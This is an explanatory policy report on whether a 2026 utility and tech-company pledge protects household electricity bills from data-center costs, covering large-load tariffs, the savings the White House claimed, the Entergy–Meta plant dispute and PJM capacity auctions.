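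If equipment becomes stranded, meaning the utility can no longer recover its cost from the customer it was built for, some states let the utility sell bonds and repay them through a charge on customers' bills. The bonds lower the interest cost, but customers still pay. In 2025, Kentucky's commission approved bonds for Kentucky Power that covered, among other things, costs from coal units that stopped running in 2015.

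### How do the tools differ for cooperatives?

Most local cooperatives own the poles and wires but buy their power from a wholesale supplier, often a larger cooperative they own together. A local tariff can make a data center pay for its substation, but the wholesale bill may be the bigger danger. If the supplier builds a power plant for one member's data center and the data center leaves, the supplier may have to spread the cost across all the cooperatives it serves, including those that never had a data center. Cooperatives also have no outside shareholders to absorb a loss.

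Tri-State, which supplies 42 member utilities in the West, tried to solve this with a wholesale tariff for loads above 45 megawatts. FERC rejected the tariff in October 2025 because it would have required the member utilities' own customers to sign agreements and post deposits, and FERC's authority covers wholesale sales, not retail customers.

So the local cooperative has to write those protections into its own contract with the data center, on terms that match what it owes its supplier. If the cooperative commits to buying extra power for 15 years and the data center commits for only 10, the cooperative's members risk having to pay for that power in the last five years.

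Another option is to keep the data center's power separate. Rappahannock Electric Cooperative, in Virginia, supplies data centers under their own power agreements at market prices, so its other members don't share the cost of that power. Southwest Arkansas Electric Cooperative has proposed a separate energy charge that would do much the same. A 2025 Virginia law also lets cooperatives set up for-profit affiliates to sell unregulated power to customers above 90 megawatts. These arrangements protect members from the cost of the data centers' power, but not from a general rise in market prices.

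Small utilities also need tariffs with lower size thresholds. The customers of Butler Public Power District, the Nebraska signatory, together use about 24 megawatts on average. A 30-megawatt data center would more than double that load, but the tariff's special terms would not apply to it if they started at 50 megawatts.

### How common were these tariffs before the pledge?

Several of the largest signatories already had such measures, but the published counts don't show how many signatories did overall. Latitude Media counted 25 utilities, including subsidiaries of AEP, Duke, NextEra and Southern, while the Edison Electric Institute counted 24 states rather than individual companies.

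The institute's total of 24 and Latitude's 25 are hard to compare. A state with three such utilities would count once in the institute's total and three times in Latitude's. Latitude also counts proposals still waiting for approval, which the institute leaves out. The institute's "fair share agreements" may include contracts with individual customers, which other large users couldn't rely on.

At least seven of the investor-owned companies that joined the pledge already had approved tariffs or rules for large users, either directly or through a subsidiary, before it expanded on 23 July 2026: AEP, Consumers Energy, Dominion, NextEra, Pacific Gas and Electric, PPL and Southern. The number is probably higher, since this count includes only companies whose approvals are easy to confirm. Duke's proposed tariff was still under review by Florida's regulator.

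Not every large-load tariff includes all the protections described above. The database CoBank analyzed had 77 filings at the end of March 2026, some still pending. Only 33 set a numerical minimum charge, and 44 required additional collateral. A utility could therefore have a large-load tariff when it signed the pledge but no fixed minimum to collect if a data center used less than half of the power it ordered.

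## Are the savings credited to the pledge real, and did it cause them?

Some of the savings are probably real, but most are the utilities' own forecasts, and the pledge doesn't seem to have caused any of them. When the White House announced the expansion on 23 July 2026, it listed seven examples as evidence that the pledge was "already delivering real relief". At least three of the underlying deals date from 2025, before the pledge existed, and Michigan's regulators had not yet approved a fourth.

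### The seven examples

The White House gave no dates for the deals and did not say what it was comparing the savings with. The Edison Electric Institute cited several of the same deals that day, also without dates. The table adds published information from regulators, companies and news reports, and splits the Michigan example in two.

| Example | Date | Saving claimed | Whose figure | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
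| DTE and Google, Michigan | Announced March 2026, approved October 2026 | $1.7 billion | DTE | 20 years |
| DTE and Oracle, Michigan | Approved December 2025 | $300 million | Probably DTE | Unclear |
| NiSource with Amazon and Alphabet, Indiana | Not stated | At least $1.4 billion | NiSource | 15 years |
| Southern Company, Georgia | Rate freeze from July 2025 | More than $1.7 billion | Probably Southern | Not stated |
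| Entergy and Amazon, Mississippi | Not stated | Roughly $2 billion | Probably Entergy | Not stated |
| Alliant and QTS, Wisconsin | Not stated | A five-year rate freeze | None given | 5 years |
| Entergy and Meta, Louisiana | Approved August 2025 | $2.65 billion | Entergy | 20 years |
| Crusoe, Texas | Not stated | None | None given | None |

The Louisiana figure comes from Entergy. The White House claimed only that Meta pays all the costs of connecting its data center.

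Entergy was also the clearest about its baseline. In *Statement from Phillip May, President and CEO, Entergy Louisiana*, May wrote that Meta's payments would leave bills "lower than they otherwise would have been". Most of the other savings are probably forecasts of the same kind, so a customer could receive the full saving and still pay more than today.

NiSource's $1.4 billion is about $93 million a year. The Edison Electric Institute cites Entergy's estimate of $7 billion in total savings for 2.3 million customers in Arkansas, Louisiana and Mississippi. That is about $3,000 per customer, or $150 a year if spread over 20 years, though the average includes businesses. In late August, Entergy (2026) announced that the first money from data centers had begun to lower customers' bills. If accurate, the announcement is some of the best evidence that any of these savings have arrived, but it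 came five weeks after the White House said relief was already being delivered.

The White House seems to have mistakenly placed Alliant's rate freeze in Wisconsin. According to the Edison Electric Institute, regulators approved a five-year freeze for Alliant's residential customers in Iowa, and the QTS project it mentions is in Cedar Rapids. Alliant serves both states and has its headquarters in Wisconsin, which may explain the error.

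Crusoe's campus in Texas generates its own power, which may stop it from raising other customers' bills. But a data center that buys nothing from the grid also contributes nothing to the grid's fixed costs, so it has no obvious way to lower those bills.

### Did the pledge come first?

Latitude Media reported that the White House had taken credit for a handful of deals between utilities and hyperscalers that all predated the pledge. The known dates mostly support this. Trump announced the pledge in February 2026. Georgia Power had announced its freeze in July 2025. Louisiana's commission approved Entergy's deal with Meta by 4 votes to 1 on 20 August 2025 (Muller, 2025, *Entergy Louisiana gains regulatory approval for massive Meta power project*), and Michigan's commission approved the Oracle contracts on 18 December 2025.

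The exception is DTE's deal with Google, which the companies made public after Google signed the pledge in March but before utilities joined in the July expansion. Advisor Perspectives' *Google Ties Data Center to 20-Year Power Deal, Solar Investment* (2026) described it as a proposal on 19 March, two weeks after Google signed.

The pledge is still unlikely to have produced the deal. Google agreed to cover the full cost of 1,600 megawatts of new renewable energy and 480 megawatts of battery storage, and companies don't usually negotiate a 20-year contract of that size in two weeks. The pledge could have influenced the final terms, or just the timing of the announcement.

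The deals in Indiana, Mississippi and Wisconsin are harder to check without dates. Even if some are more recent, the White House would still need to show that the companies agreed to something they would otherwise have refused. It has not tried to show this for any of the seven examples.

### What is Georgia Power's customer saving?

The White House said that Southern Company was freezing base rates in Georgia through 2029 and saving the typical household more than $100 a year. Other accounts have the freeze ending in 2028, or put the saving at about $50. The numbers are easier to reconcile if they describe three separate measures by Southern's subsidiary Georgia Power:

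- **A freeze through 2028.** Georgia Power attributed this to revenue from data centers and manufacturers, according to Latitude Media.
- **A cut of about $50 a year.** The Edison Electric Institute says regulators approved this after the freeze.
- **A reduction of $102 a year for residential customers in 2029.** Latitude Media reports that the utility expects growth in demand to make this possible.

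The best-supported end date for the freeze is 2028. The White House probably combined the freeze with the reduction planned for 2029. Regulators may have extended the freeze by a year, but neither Latitude Media nor the Edison Electric Institute mentions this.

The "more than $100" figure matches the $102 reduction, which was still more than two years away when the White House described it as relief. The $50 cut comes sooner, but it is less clear that data centers paid for it. The Edison Electric Institute credits data centers with the freeze and mentions the cut in the same sentence.

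The freeze also followed six rate increases between 2022 and early 2025, which Latitude Media says paid for grid upgrades, new nuclear reactors and high fuel costs. Georgia Power's customers are therefore getting several years of stable base rates, but at a much higher level than before the increases. Base rates usually exclude fuel, so the total bill can still change. A freeze can also postpone costs to the next rate case, which would erase part of the saving.

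### How solid are DTE's savings?

DTE's data center deals have drawn more scrutiny than most of the others, but the forecasts are still hard to check. DTE expects the Google contracts to bring existing customers nearly $1.7 billion in what it calls "affordability benefits". Planet Detroit reported that DTE planned to present its cost-benefit analysis in later rate cases, so the commission had to decide on the contracts before anyone had fully tested that estimate.

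Spread evenly over 20 years, $1.7 billion is $85 million a year. Money that arrives later is worth less than money today, so at a discount rate of 7% those savings would be worth about $900 million now. DTE may already have applied such a discount when it calculated the $1.7 billion.

None of the money could have reached customers by July 2026. The data center is due to start taking power in December 2027 and reach full demand a year later, according to Planet Detroit (2026).

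Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, raised the separate concern that DTE could keep the project's benefits as profit. The Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel Files Testimony to Protect Ratepayers in Google Data Center Proposal* (2026) argues that the commission should therefore track the project's costs and benefits. The concern is reasonable because rates generally stay the same until regulators reset them. If a data center's payments exceed the cost of serving it in the meantime, the utility may keep the difference.

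Nessel also wanted Google to face a higher minimum charge and exit fee. Allnutt (2026) reported on 1 October, in *Michigan regulators OK DTE contracts for Google data center*, that the commission had unanimously approved the contracts with the 80% minimum DTE proposed. That was ten weeks after the White House counted the savings. Nessel challenged the approval on 30 October.

The Oracle contracts, for a 1.4-gigawatt data center that Oracle and OpenAI plan to use, received less public scrutiny but came with a stronger guarantee. The commission approved them without a contested hearing, so consumer groups could not question DTE's witnesses, and the public versions were partly redacted. But commissioners required DTE to absorb the loss if the projected $300 million saving doesn't appear, according to Bridge Michigan. That requirement goes beyond what the pledge asks of any signatory, and it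 gives DTE a good reason not to exaggerate the saving.

If the $300 million is a total, the two Michigan deals would save customers about $2 billion, just enough to justify the White House's claim of "billions". If it is a yearly figure, the deals would save several times as much.

DTE has also promised not to request another rate increase until at least 2028, provided that both data centers come online. This offer is weaker than Georgia's freeze because it depends on Google and Oracle finishing their projects, and because DTE made it while asking for one more increase before the pause.

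### How can a data center save money while bills go up?

A data center can make a household's bill lower than it would otherwise have been, even if the bill still rises. If the bill goes from $150 to $163 a month, and the utility estimates that it would have reached $170 without the data center, the estimated saving is $7 a month. The size of the saving depends on the utility's $170 estimate.

The utility will probably advertise the $7 saving, but a customer looking at old bills will only find the $13 increase.

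A small error in the estimate can account for most of the saving. Suppose the $170 includes $5 for a power plant that the utility bought early because of the data center. Without the data center, the bill would have risen to only $165, so the true saving is $2 a month, not $7.

The forecast savings also depend on the data center opening on time and using as much power as planned, because the utility may have assumed the center would pay more than the minimum charge.

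The savings estimates that the White House listed seem to come mostly from companies with an interest in getting the projects approved. The estimates may still be right, but outsiders have good reason to check the calculations before accepting them, and an independent estimate would help.

### What were the same utilities asking for?

Utilities requested $18.6 billion in rate increases in the first half of 2026, according to *Utility Bills Are Rising* (2026), a report by PowerLines, a nonprofit that follows utility regulation. They requested $9.2 billion of that between April and June, a record for the second quarter. Latitude Media reported the total alongside the savings the White House announced.

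The comparison is imperfect because the $18.6 billion covers gas as well as electricity and includes companies that had not signed the pledge, such as Eversource. Utilities also rarely get everything they ask for. PowerLines found that regulators approved 58% of the money requested in 2023 and 2024. But regulators had rejected outright only two of 83 requests from 2025, although nearly half were still pending at the start of 2026.

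Several of the largest requests came from utilities that joined the pledge or whose parent companies did. Oncor is majority-owned by the signatory Sempra.

| Utility | Requested, April to June 2026 | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Dominion, Virginia | $1.5 billion in three requests | $1.1 billion was for fuel costs it had not yet recovered |
| Oncor, Texas | $1.2 billion | Grid spending, largely for the oil and gas industry and data centers |
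| Duke, North Carolina | More than $800 million | Fuel costs after a cold winter, on top of a $1.7 billion request |
| DTE, Michigan | $474 million | Regulators had approved $242.4 million in February |
| Consumers Energy, Michigan | $456 million | Regulators had just approved $276.6 million |

These requests don't show that the data center savings are false. Dominion's largest request and Duke's new one were for fuel, and a utility could need that money even if every data center paid its full cost. Oncor's request is harder to reconcile with the pledge, because data centers are part of the reason for the spending. The $1.2 billion figure alone doesn't show how much of the money Oncor would collect from them.

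DTE's $474 million rate increase request is more than five times the $85 million a year in savings it expects from Google. Divided among its 2.3 million electric customers, the request averages about $206 a year and the Google saving about $37. Businesses would pay part of the increase and receive part of the saving, so neither average shows what a household would pay or save. If the Oracle deal saves $300 million every year, the gap is much smaller.

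Nessel asked the commission to cut DTE's request by 71%, to about $137 million (White, 2026, *AG Nessel asks MPSC to cut DTE's proposed $474 million rate hike*). The outcome of that case could matter more to DTE's customers than the Google contract, at least until the data center opens.

Abe Silverman, a research scholar at Johns Hopkins University, told Latitude Media that it is hard to separate the cost of serving data centers from the cost of serving everyone else. But he said he often sees utilities announce savings from data centers and then file for large rate increases.

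### The Louisiana gas plant

The White House says Meta pays all the costs of connecting its Richland Parish data center in Louisiana. Even if that is true, other customers' bills could still rise, because the utility also needs enough power to serve the data center. The argument in Louisiana has been over who should pay for one particular gas plant.

In August 2025, regulators approved Entergy's deal with Meta and allowed the utility to build three gas plants for Meta's data center. In March 2026, Entergy announced plans for seven more. Together the ten plants could supply about 7,500 megawatts, roughly six times what New Orleans uses on a hot summer day, according to Axios' *Report questions Entergy's Meta rate promise* (2026). Meta would have to pay toward them for 15 to 20 years.

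Entergy also wanted to buy Cottonwood, an existing power plant just across the border in Texas. Its original proposal would have added the cost to customers' bills generally. Lane Sisung, a consultant for the Louisiana commission's staff, objected in a report on 5 June. He argued that Entergy's expected power shortage was "predominantly attributable" to Meta and that the purchase would cost the average customer $8 to $13 a month.

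Sisung also thought the price was too high. The plant's owner, Atlas Holdings, had bought it in 2024 as part of a $600 million package of 14 facilities (Muller, 2026, *Gov. Landry weighs in on Entergy's proposed power plant purchase*). Entergy was willing to pay $1.4 billion for Cottonwood alone and spend about $300 million more on improvements. The plant was more than 20 years old and had suffered turbine failures. Sisung called the price a "scarcity premium" and blamed Meta's demand for the scarcity.

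Entergy and Meta rejected his account. May replied that "no single customer is driving this acquisition" and pointed to a 2023 plan in which Entergy forecast a shortage starting in 2027. Meta announced its data center in December 2024, so the forecast did not include it. May attributed the need to growth across the state, including steel, petrochemical and natural gas export projects. A Meta spokesperson told Axios that Sisung's report was "inaccurate speculation" and that Meta "pays its own way".

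May's evidence shows that, before Meta arrived, Entergy expected to need more power, but not that it needed a 1,263-megawatt plant so soon or at that price. Building the plant early would make other customers start paying sooner, as with a power line built early.

The dispute also casts some doubt on Entergy's $2.65 billion saving, which May described as grid costs that Meta would pay in place of homes and small businesses. If the figure leaves out the cost of buying Cottonwood early, the net saving would be smaller. Straight Arrow News' *Louisiana utility’s plan to buy Texas power plant derailed over ratepayer cost* noted that Entergy had not released details of the calculation.

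In June, Governor Jeff Landry urged the commission not to let anyone "take advantage of power markets at the expense of our ratepayers", and in July he signed the pledge. Walton (2026) reported in *Under pressure, Entergy looks to mitigate cost of $1.8B Texas gas plant* that by 30 July an analyst was calling the deal "increasingly in doubt". Entergy then withdrew the proposal but said it would try to return with one that had a smaller effect on bills.

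It did so on 4 December, with a settlement described by Mckendry (2026), in *Meta agrees to cover $331 million in power costs under Entergy deal*. Meta's subsidiaries would pay in two ways:

- One would contribute $238 million toward a different Entergy plant, Westlake, which would reduce what other customers pay for that plant.
- Another would pay $93 million more for equipment at Meta's second data center in the parish. In return, the seller would take $100 million off the price of Cottonwood.

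Entergy estimates that the purchase would now add $3.60 a month to a typical household's bill in the first year, down from $7.27 under its original proposal. Sisung expects the net cost to fall to 84 cents a month once Westlake opens, which Entergy plans for October 2030. Meta would therefore cover a large part of the cost, but a typical household would still pay about $43 in the first year.

Sisung now says that delays at other power projects have strengthened the case for the purchase, although he still expects Entergy to have more capacity than it needs in the first years. He continues to describe Meta's demand as one of the "principal drivers" of the near-term shortage. If he is right, some of the $3.60 is a data center cost that the pledge was supposed to keep off household bills.

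The $331 million is more plausibly a saving from the pledge than anything on the White House's list, because Meta agreed to it after Meta, Entergy and Landry had all signed. But the commission probably deserves more of the credit than the pledge does. Entergy could not add the purchase to customers' rates without the commission's approval, and the commission's consultant had called the cost unreasonable. Meta had signed the pledge in March, yet the version of the deal that Sisung reviewed in June left other customers to pay.

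The commission was due to vote on the purchase on 16 December, and separately on the seven new gas plants. Three groups had asked a court to block the fast-track process for the new plants, and one of the plants already under construction for Meta was over its original budget, according to *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval* (Hawkins, 2026). Under the settlement, Meta's subsidiaries would still owe the $331 million if the commission rejected the seven plants.

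## Which data center costs lie outside a utility's control?

A utility has the least control over what it pays others for power, fuel and regional transmission lines. Data centers can push up all of these prices, and the utility usually passes the increase on to its customers. This can happen even when the data center pays its own bills in full or is in another state.

The best evidence comes from PJM, which runs an auction for power plant capacity. Much of the Southeast has no such auction. Utilities there, like Georgia Power, mostly own their plants or buy power under long contracts, so the state commission can usually decide who pays the costs of serving a data center.

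### How the capacity market works

Capacity is the ability to produce power when demand peaks. PJM pays power plants to keep it available, on top of what they earn by selling electricity.

1. PJM forecasts peak demand for a future year, normally three years ahead. The forecast includes data centers that utilities expect to serve.
2. It adds a reserve for breakdowns and extreme weather. The total is the amount of capacity it tries to buy.
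3. Power plant owners offer their capacity at a price per megawatt-day, meaning one megawatt for one day. Customers willing to cut their use in an emergency can make offers too.
4. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and stops when it has enough. The last offer it needs sets the price, and every accepted seller gets that price.
5. Utilities and other electricity suppliers pay for the capacity according to their customers' peak demand, and pass the cost on.

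The fourth step exposes everyone to a data center's demand. Suppose a region needs 10,000 megawatts, and its power plants offer exactly that much at $50 per megawatt-day or less. The next cheapest offer is $300. The price is $50, and customers pay $500,000 a day.

Now a data center needs 500 megawatts, so the region needs some of the $300 plants. The data center pays $150,000 a day, the full market price of its capacity. But everyone else also pays $300, so their cost rises from $500,000 to $3 million a day. A large-load tariff can make the data center pay its $150,000, but it can't bring the other customers' price back down to $50.

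The data center could avoid this by adding a new 500-megawatt plant, if the plant offers its capacity for $50 or less. Buying the output of an existing plant wouldn't help, because only 9,500 megawatts of cheap capacity would be left for everyone else and the price would still rise to $300. The pledge's loose phrase "new or otherwise additive power plants" therefore matters a great deal in PJM.

### What have the auctions cost?

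The table combines prices from the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) with the shortfalls PJM reported. The last column is calculated for a household that draws 2 kilowatts, or 0.002 megawatts, when grid demand peaks.

| Delivery year, June to May | Price per megawatt-day | Shortfall across PJM | Household's cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | $28.92 | None | $21 |
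| 2025–26 | $269.92 | None | $197 |
| 2026–27 | $329.17 (capped) | None | $240 |
| 2027–28 | $333.44 (capped) | 6,517 megawatts | $243 |
| 2028–29 | $325.00 (capped) | 6,831 megawatts | $237 |

The price rose by about $300 per megawatt-day between the first and third rows. For this household, that adds about $219 a year (0.002 × 300 × 365), or roughly $18 a month, before other charges.

Not every household in the region pays the full increase. PJM (2026) notes that suppliers aren't exposed to the auction price for demand they cover with their own power plants or long-term contracts. Households should pay more of the increase where the local utility owns no power plants, as with AEP Ohio and PPL's Pennsylvania utility, although the company supplying the power may have bought some of it in advance.

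When the utilities signed the pledge, capacity prices were already fixed through May 2029. PJM had announced the latest results nine days earlier, on 14 July 2026.

Without the price cap, the July auction would have produced a much higher price of $554.72, and $776.69 around Chicago, according to New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement*. At $554.72, the household in the table would pay about $405 a year. The market monitor estimated that the cap saved customers $13.1 billion in its first two auctions, Utility Dive reported.

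The cap limits prices but doesn't add power plants. Only 525 megawatts of new plants and upgrades cleared the July auction, at a price more than eleven times that of 2024–25. The last two auctions were the first in PJM's history in which the whole region fell short of its reliability requirement. With the price stuck at the cap, more data center demand mostly reduces reserves, which raises households' risk of blackouts instead of their bills.

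### How much of this is due to data centers?

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes $6.3 billion (38%) of the $16.4 billion in charges from the July capacity auction to data centers. Over the last four auctions, it attributes $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion to them, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026).

These estimates compare the actual charges with what they would have been without any data centers, whether already running or only expected by PJM. If the 38% applied evenly, data centers would account for about $90 of the $237 a year that the household in the table will pay. The real amount is probably lower, because the $6.3 billion seems to include what data centers pay for their own capacity.

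Joseph Bowring, who heads the monitor, told Utility Dive that the technology companies' March pledge was impossible to meet under PJM's current rules. He thinks data centers should contract for their own power plants, and that PJM should hold separate auctions, with 15-year contracts, for those that can't. In the hypothetical, the data center would then pay $300 for its 500 megawatts while everyone else kept paying $50.

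Some of the blame may belong to PJM. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue that errors in how PJM decides what to buy cost the region's residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells energy data, and they rebuilt PJM's model to make the estimate. Their argument doesn't necessarily contradict Bowring's, since he estimated the costs data centers added under PJM's rules and they estimated the savings from better modeling. If PJM buys more capacity than it needs, each extra megawatt of data center demand raises costs more, and both estimates could count some of the same money.

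PJM also has to rely on forecasts because it buys capacity for data centers years before they open, and some of them never will. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that utilities in the region had since lowered their forecasts for large customers. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought PJM might need as little as 630 megawatts from a special purchase that it had planned at 6,800. Some of the demand behind the July price may therefore arrive late or not at all, but customers will still pay that price until May 2029.

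A utility has some influence over the capacity price through the demand it reports. Reporting every early request as likely demand could raise prices for the whole region. A signatory could help by counting only customers that have made financial commitments like those AEP Ohio requires, but the published pledge doesn't include this step.

### Electricity and gas prices

Besides capacity, utilities buy the electricity itself, at wholesale prices that change through the day. In each hour, the most expensive plant the region needs generally sets the price. Data centers run day and night, so the region needs its costlier plants for more hours of the year.

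A household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year pays $10 more a year for every $1 increase in the price of a megawatt-hour. According to Bowring, data centers are already raising energy prices for PJM's customers, though he didn't say by how much.

If enough data centers need gas power, they could also raise the price of natural gas for other power plants and for homes that use it for heating. When gas becomes more expensive, electricity usually does too, because gas plants make up 46% of the capacity PJM secured for 2028–29.

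A data center that generates its own power from gas could still affect gas prices. Crusoe's campus in Texas, for example, buys fuel in the same market as everyone else. One campus would make little difference to the price, but dozens might.

Latitude Media lists gas and electricity prices among the costs that special deals with data centers often don't address. A base-rate freeze like Georgia Power's usually wouldn't protect households from a gas price increase. It would also be hard to prove how much of an increase came from data centers, because cold winters and exports raise gas prices too.

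### Transmission lines that several states pay for

Unlike a local substation, a high-voltage line that crosses several states has no obvious customer, and PJM spreads part of the cost of its largest lines across the whole region.

If data centers in one state need a $1 billion transmission line and the region divides the cost by peak demand, a neighboring utility with 10% of the region's peak owes $100 million, even if it serves no data centers. That utility's state commission can decide how to split the bill between households and factories, but it generally can't refuse the bill, because FERC approves the rules for dividing the cost.

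When the cost of a transmission line is spread over many utilities, the utility that serves the data centers may have a tariff that collects its full share from them. But that money covers the utility's own grid costs and can't reimburse customers in the next state. The technology companies promised to pay for the grid upgrades their data centers require, but the pledge doesn't explain how they would do so when utilities share the cost of a line.

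FERC ordered PJM to revise its rules for connecting large customers. In July, consumer advocates from five states argued that the order didn't settle who should pay for network upgrades (Howland, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*, 2026).

Data centers aren't the only reason for these costs. Johns Hopkins researcher Abe Silverman told Latitude Media that utilities in PJM were already investing in the grid before the AI boom. A new power line may also replace an old one or make blackouts less likely for everyone.

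Some signatories also collect transmission charges. AEP owns high-voltage lines as well as local utilities, so a charge that one utility can't control may be revenue for another.

### Why do the studies disagree?

On the day the pledge expanded, the Edison Electric Institute announced that recent reports "show data centers are not driving up electric bills". It cited the research institute EPRI, Columbia University and the consulting firm Brattle. It also cited older work by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Charles River Associates, but noted that these findings applied outside PJM. About 67 million people, nearly a fifth of the country, live in the region PJM serves.

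The same day, Boak and Daly reported that the consulting firm ICF had projected that growing electricity demand could raise monthly bills by 15% to 40% by 2030. The table compares these studies with the two other estimates of data centers' effect on costs.

| Study | Region and period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI, Columbia and Brattle | Not stated by the Edison Electric Institute | Not stated by the institute | Large customers put downward pressure on rates |
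| Charles River Associates | Outside PJM; period not stated by the institute | Not stated by the institute | Other customers largely shielded, and some benefit |
| Lawrence Berkeley | US states, 2019 to 2025 | Compares changes in prices with growth in demand | Prices generally fell where data center demand grew most |
| North Carolina State | United States, future scenarios | Models the power system | Average costs 6% to 29% higher, counting cryptocurrency mines |
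| ICF | To 2030 | Projection | Bills 15% to 40% higher |
| Monitoring Analytics | PJM, June 2025 to May 2029 | Compares auction charges with and without data centers | $29.4 billion in added charges |

Utilities provide much of EPRI's funding, and the Department of Energy funds Lawrence Berkeley. Brattle, Charles River Associates and ICF all do paid work for energy companies. The Edison Electric Institute doesn't say who paid for the reports it cites, and the news report on ICF's projection doesn't name a client. None of this is a reason to dismiss the studies, but a study is easier to trust when readers know who commissioned it. PJM's members pay for Monitoring Analytics' work, and Monitoring Analytics has been campaigning for changes to PJM's rules.

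The results could all be right, even though they seem to conflict. Lawrence Berkeley studied past years when many grids had spare capacity, while ICF and North Carolina State looked ahead to years when utilities will need to build much more, at today's higher equipment prices.

They also measured different things. ICF's range covers the effect of growth in electricity demand, including demand from factories and electric cars, not just data centers. The monitor counted only capacity charges and left out any money that data centers contribute to the local grid. If a data center in Ohio saved a household $40 a year on delivery charges while data centers across PJM added $90 to its capacity charges, the household would pay $50 more overall. A study of the local utility's rates would show only the saving, and a study of the auction would show only the added cost.

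The utilities' claim that data centers aren't raising bills is hard to defend within PJM. Outside PJM, the evidence so far mostly supports it, but that support is weaker for the next few years because several regions are using up their spare capacity.

### The January 2026 statement on PJM

Politicians had recognized the problem in PJM before the pledge existed. On 16 January 2026, the Trump administration and the governors of all 13 PJM states signed a statement of principles for changing how the grid operator works. Kramer (2026), in *Shapiro backs plan with Trump admin to slow rising electricity prices*, described its two main proposals:

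- **Keep the price cap.** Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, had won the original cap in a legal settlement with PJM a year earlier. His office estimated that extending it would save customers up to $27 billion over several years.
- **Hold a one-time auction for new power plants.** Technology companies would bid for 15-year contracts, so they would pay for the plants built to serve them and would also have to commit to how much power they need.

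The White House and the governors don't run PJM, and they didn't invite it to the signing. PJM's board responded the same day by announcing a "backstop" purchase of new generation, according to CBS News' *Trump administration calls on tech companies to pay energy bill*. Jeff Dennis of the Electricity Customer Alliance told Kramer that the plan addressed only part of the problem, because a shortage of long-distance lines and slow permitting were also holding back new plants.

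PJM carried out the easier half of the statement by extending the price cap with FERC's approval. The cap held down the price in July and covers one more auction. PJM still hadn't bought any backstop power when White House spokeswoman Taylor Rogers complained on 23 July that it had failed to implement the statement. Her complaint was only partly right, because PJM had extended the cap.

On 31 July, PJM asked FERC to approve the purchase. It warned that the plan's success would depend on states protecting their own retail customers from cost shifts, as Howland reported in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (2026). PJM could sign a 15-year contract on behalf of data centers that never open, leaving someone else to pay for it.

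FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay. *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM had meant to start accepting offers on 30 September but had to delay. By November, PJM had a revised plan, which might be less than a tenth of the original size.

FERC has been more receptive to measures that add supply. In June it accepted a fast track for connecting large power projects to the grid, which lets PJM consider up to ten requests a year, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves PJM's Tariff Revisions for an Expedited Interconnection Track* (2026). More plants should eventually lower prices for everyone, but they will take years to build, and the fast track doesn't make data centers pay for them.

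### PJM's August filing

On 13 August PJM asked FERC to approve treating new data centers that bring their own power differently from those that don't, citing the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in support. PJM expected 32 gigawatts of growth between 2024 and 2030 and attributed 30 of them to data centers, the American Public Power Association reported.

A data center with enough new capacity of its own would connect normally. One without it would get "interim" service, and when supplies ran dangerously low, PJM would tell utilities to cut power to it before households. PJM would divide the cuts in proportion to each area's new demand that wasn't covered by new capacity. If two areas had 600 and 400 megawatts of such demand and PJM needed to save 500, the first would cut 300 and the second 200.

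Most important for household bills, PJM would exclude new data centers without their own supply when calculating how much capacity to buy, starting with the auction for 2029–30. In the hypothetical region, PJM would still buy 10,000 megawatts at $50, and the data center would have to bring a plant or risk losing power. This is close to what the technology companies had promised to do voluntarily, but it adds a penalty for those that don't.

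FERC rejected most of PJM's filing on 9 October, and Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026) reported that only two small pieces survived. FERC found that the plan for cutting off data centers intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory, as Howland reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026). Federal law leaves retail sales of electricity to the states, and selling power to a data center is usually a retail sale. PJM had tried to avoid this objection by giving its orders to utilities and letting them and the states choose which customers to cut.

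Earlier in the year, FERC had also rejected a complaint from Bowring's company, PJM's market monitor. The company wanted a ruling that PJM could add large data centers only when it had the power plants and lines to serve them reliably. The commissioners unanimously found that the monitor hadn't proved its case, according to the New York State Reliability Council's summary, *FERC Denies PJM IMM Large Loads Complaint* (2026).

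A state can require its utilities to cut off data centers in an emergency, or to serve only those that bring their own power. But it can't change the price set by an auction that also covers 12 other states, where its neighbors' data centers still count toward demand. Silverman told Latitude Media that "no state can protect themselves entirely" from the higher market costs.

Many of the signatories have some influence over these costs because they are PJM members and take part in developing its rules. They could support a separate PJM auction for data centers, although those that own power plants may earn more when capacity prices are high.

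The next auction, for 2029–30, was due in December 2026. In November, state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor urged PJM to postpone it until data centers were removed from the forecast. They argued that going ahead as planned could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, 2026).

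## Can anyone hold a utility to the pledge?

Nobody can enforce the pledge itself. A state commission can enforce much the same promise once it is part of a tariff, an order or an approved contract. North Carolina's commission approved new terms for Duke Energy's data center customers in November 2026. Congress has tried to push other states toward similar terms, but its bill stalled in the Senate.

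### Is the pledge legally binding?

Almost certainly, no one can hold a utility to the pledge. It is voluntary and has no auditor, penalty or complaint procedure. State commissions don't have to follow it. They still decide which costs a utility can collect and from whom, as McLaughlin noted when Duke signed.

If a utility signed the pledge and then charged a data center the 6-cent rate from the earlier hypothetical, a household it serves would struggle to win in court. Judges usually enforce a promise only if its terms are definite and the other side gave something in return. The pledge never defines "full cost", and the household gave the utility nothing in return for it.

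Courts also generally apply the filed rate doctrine, under which a utility must charge the rate its regulator approved and a customer can't sue for a different one. In 1998 the US Supreme Court used the federal version to reject a telephone reseller's claim that AT&T had promised it more than the tariff provided.

A state attorney general might have a better case if a utility advertised the pledge as a guarantee against higher bills, but winning an advertising case wouldn't make a data center pay more.

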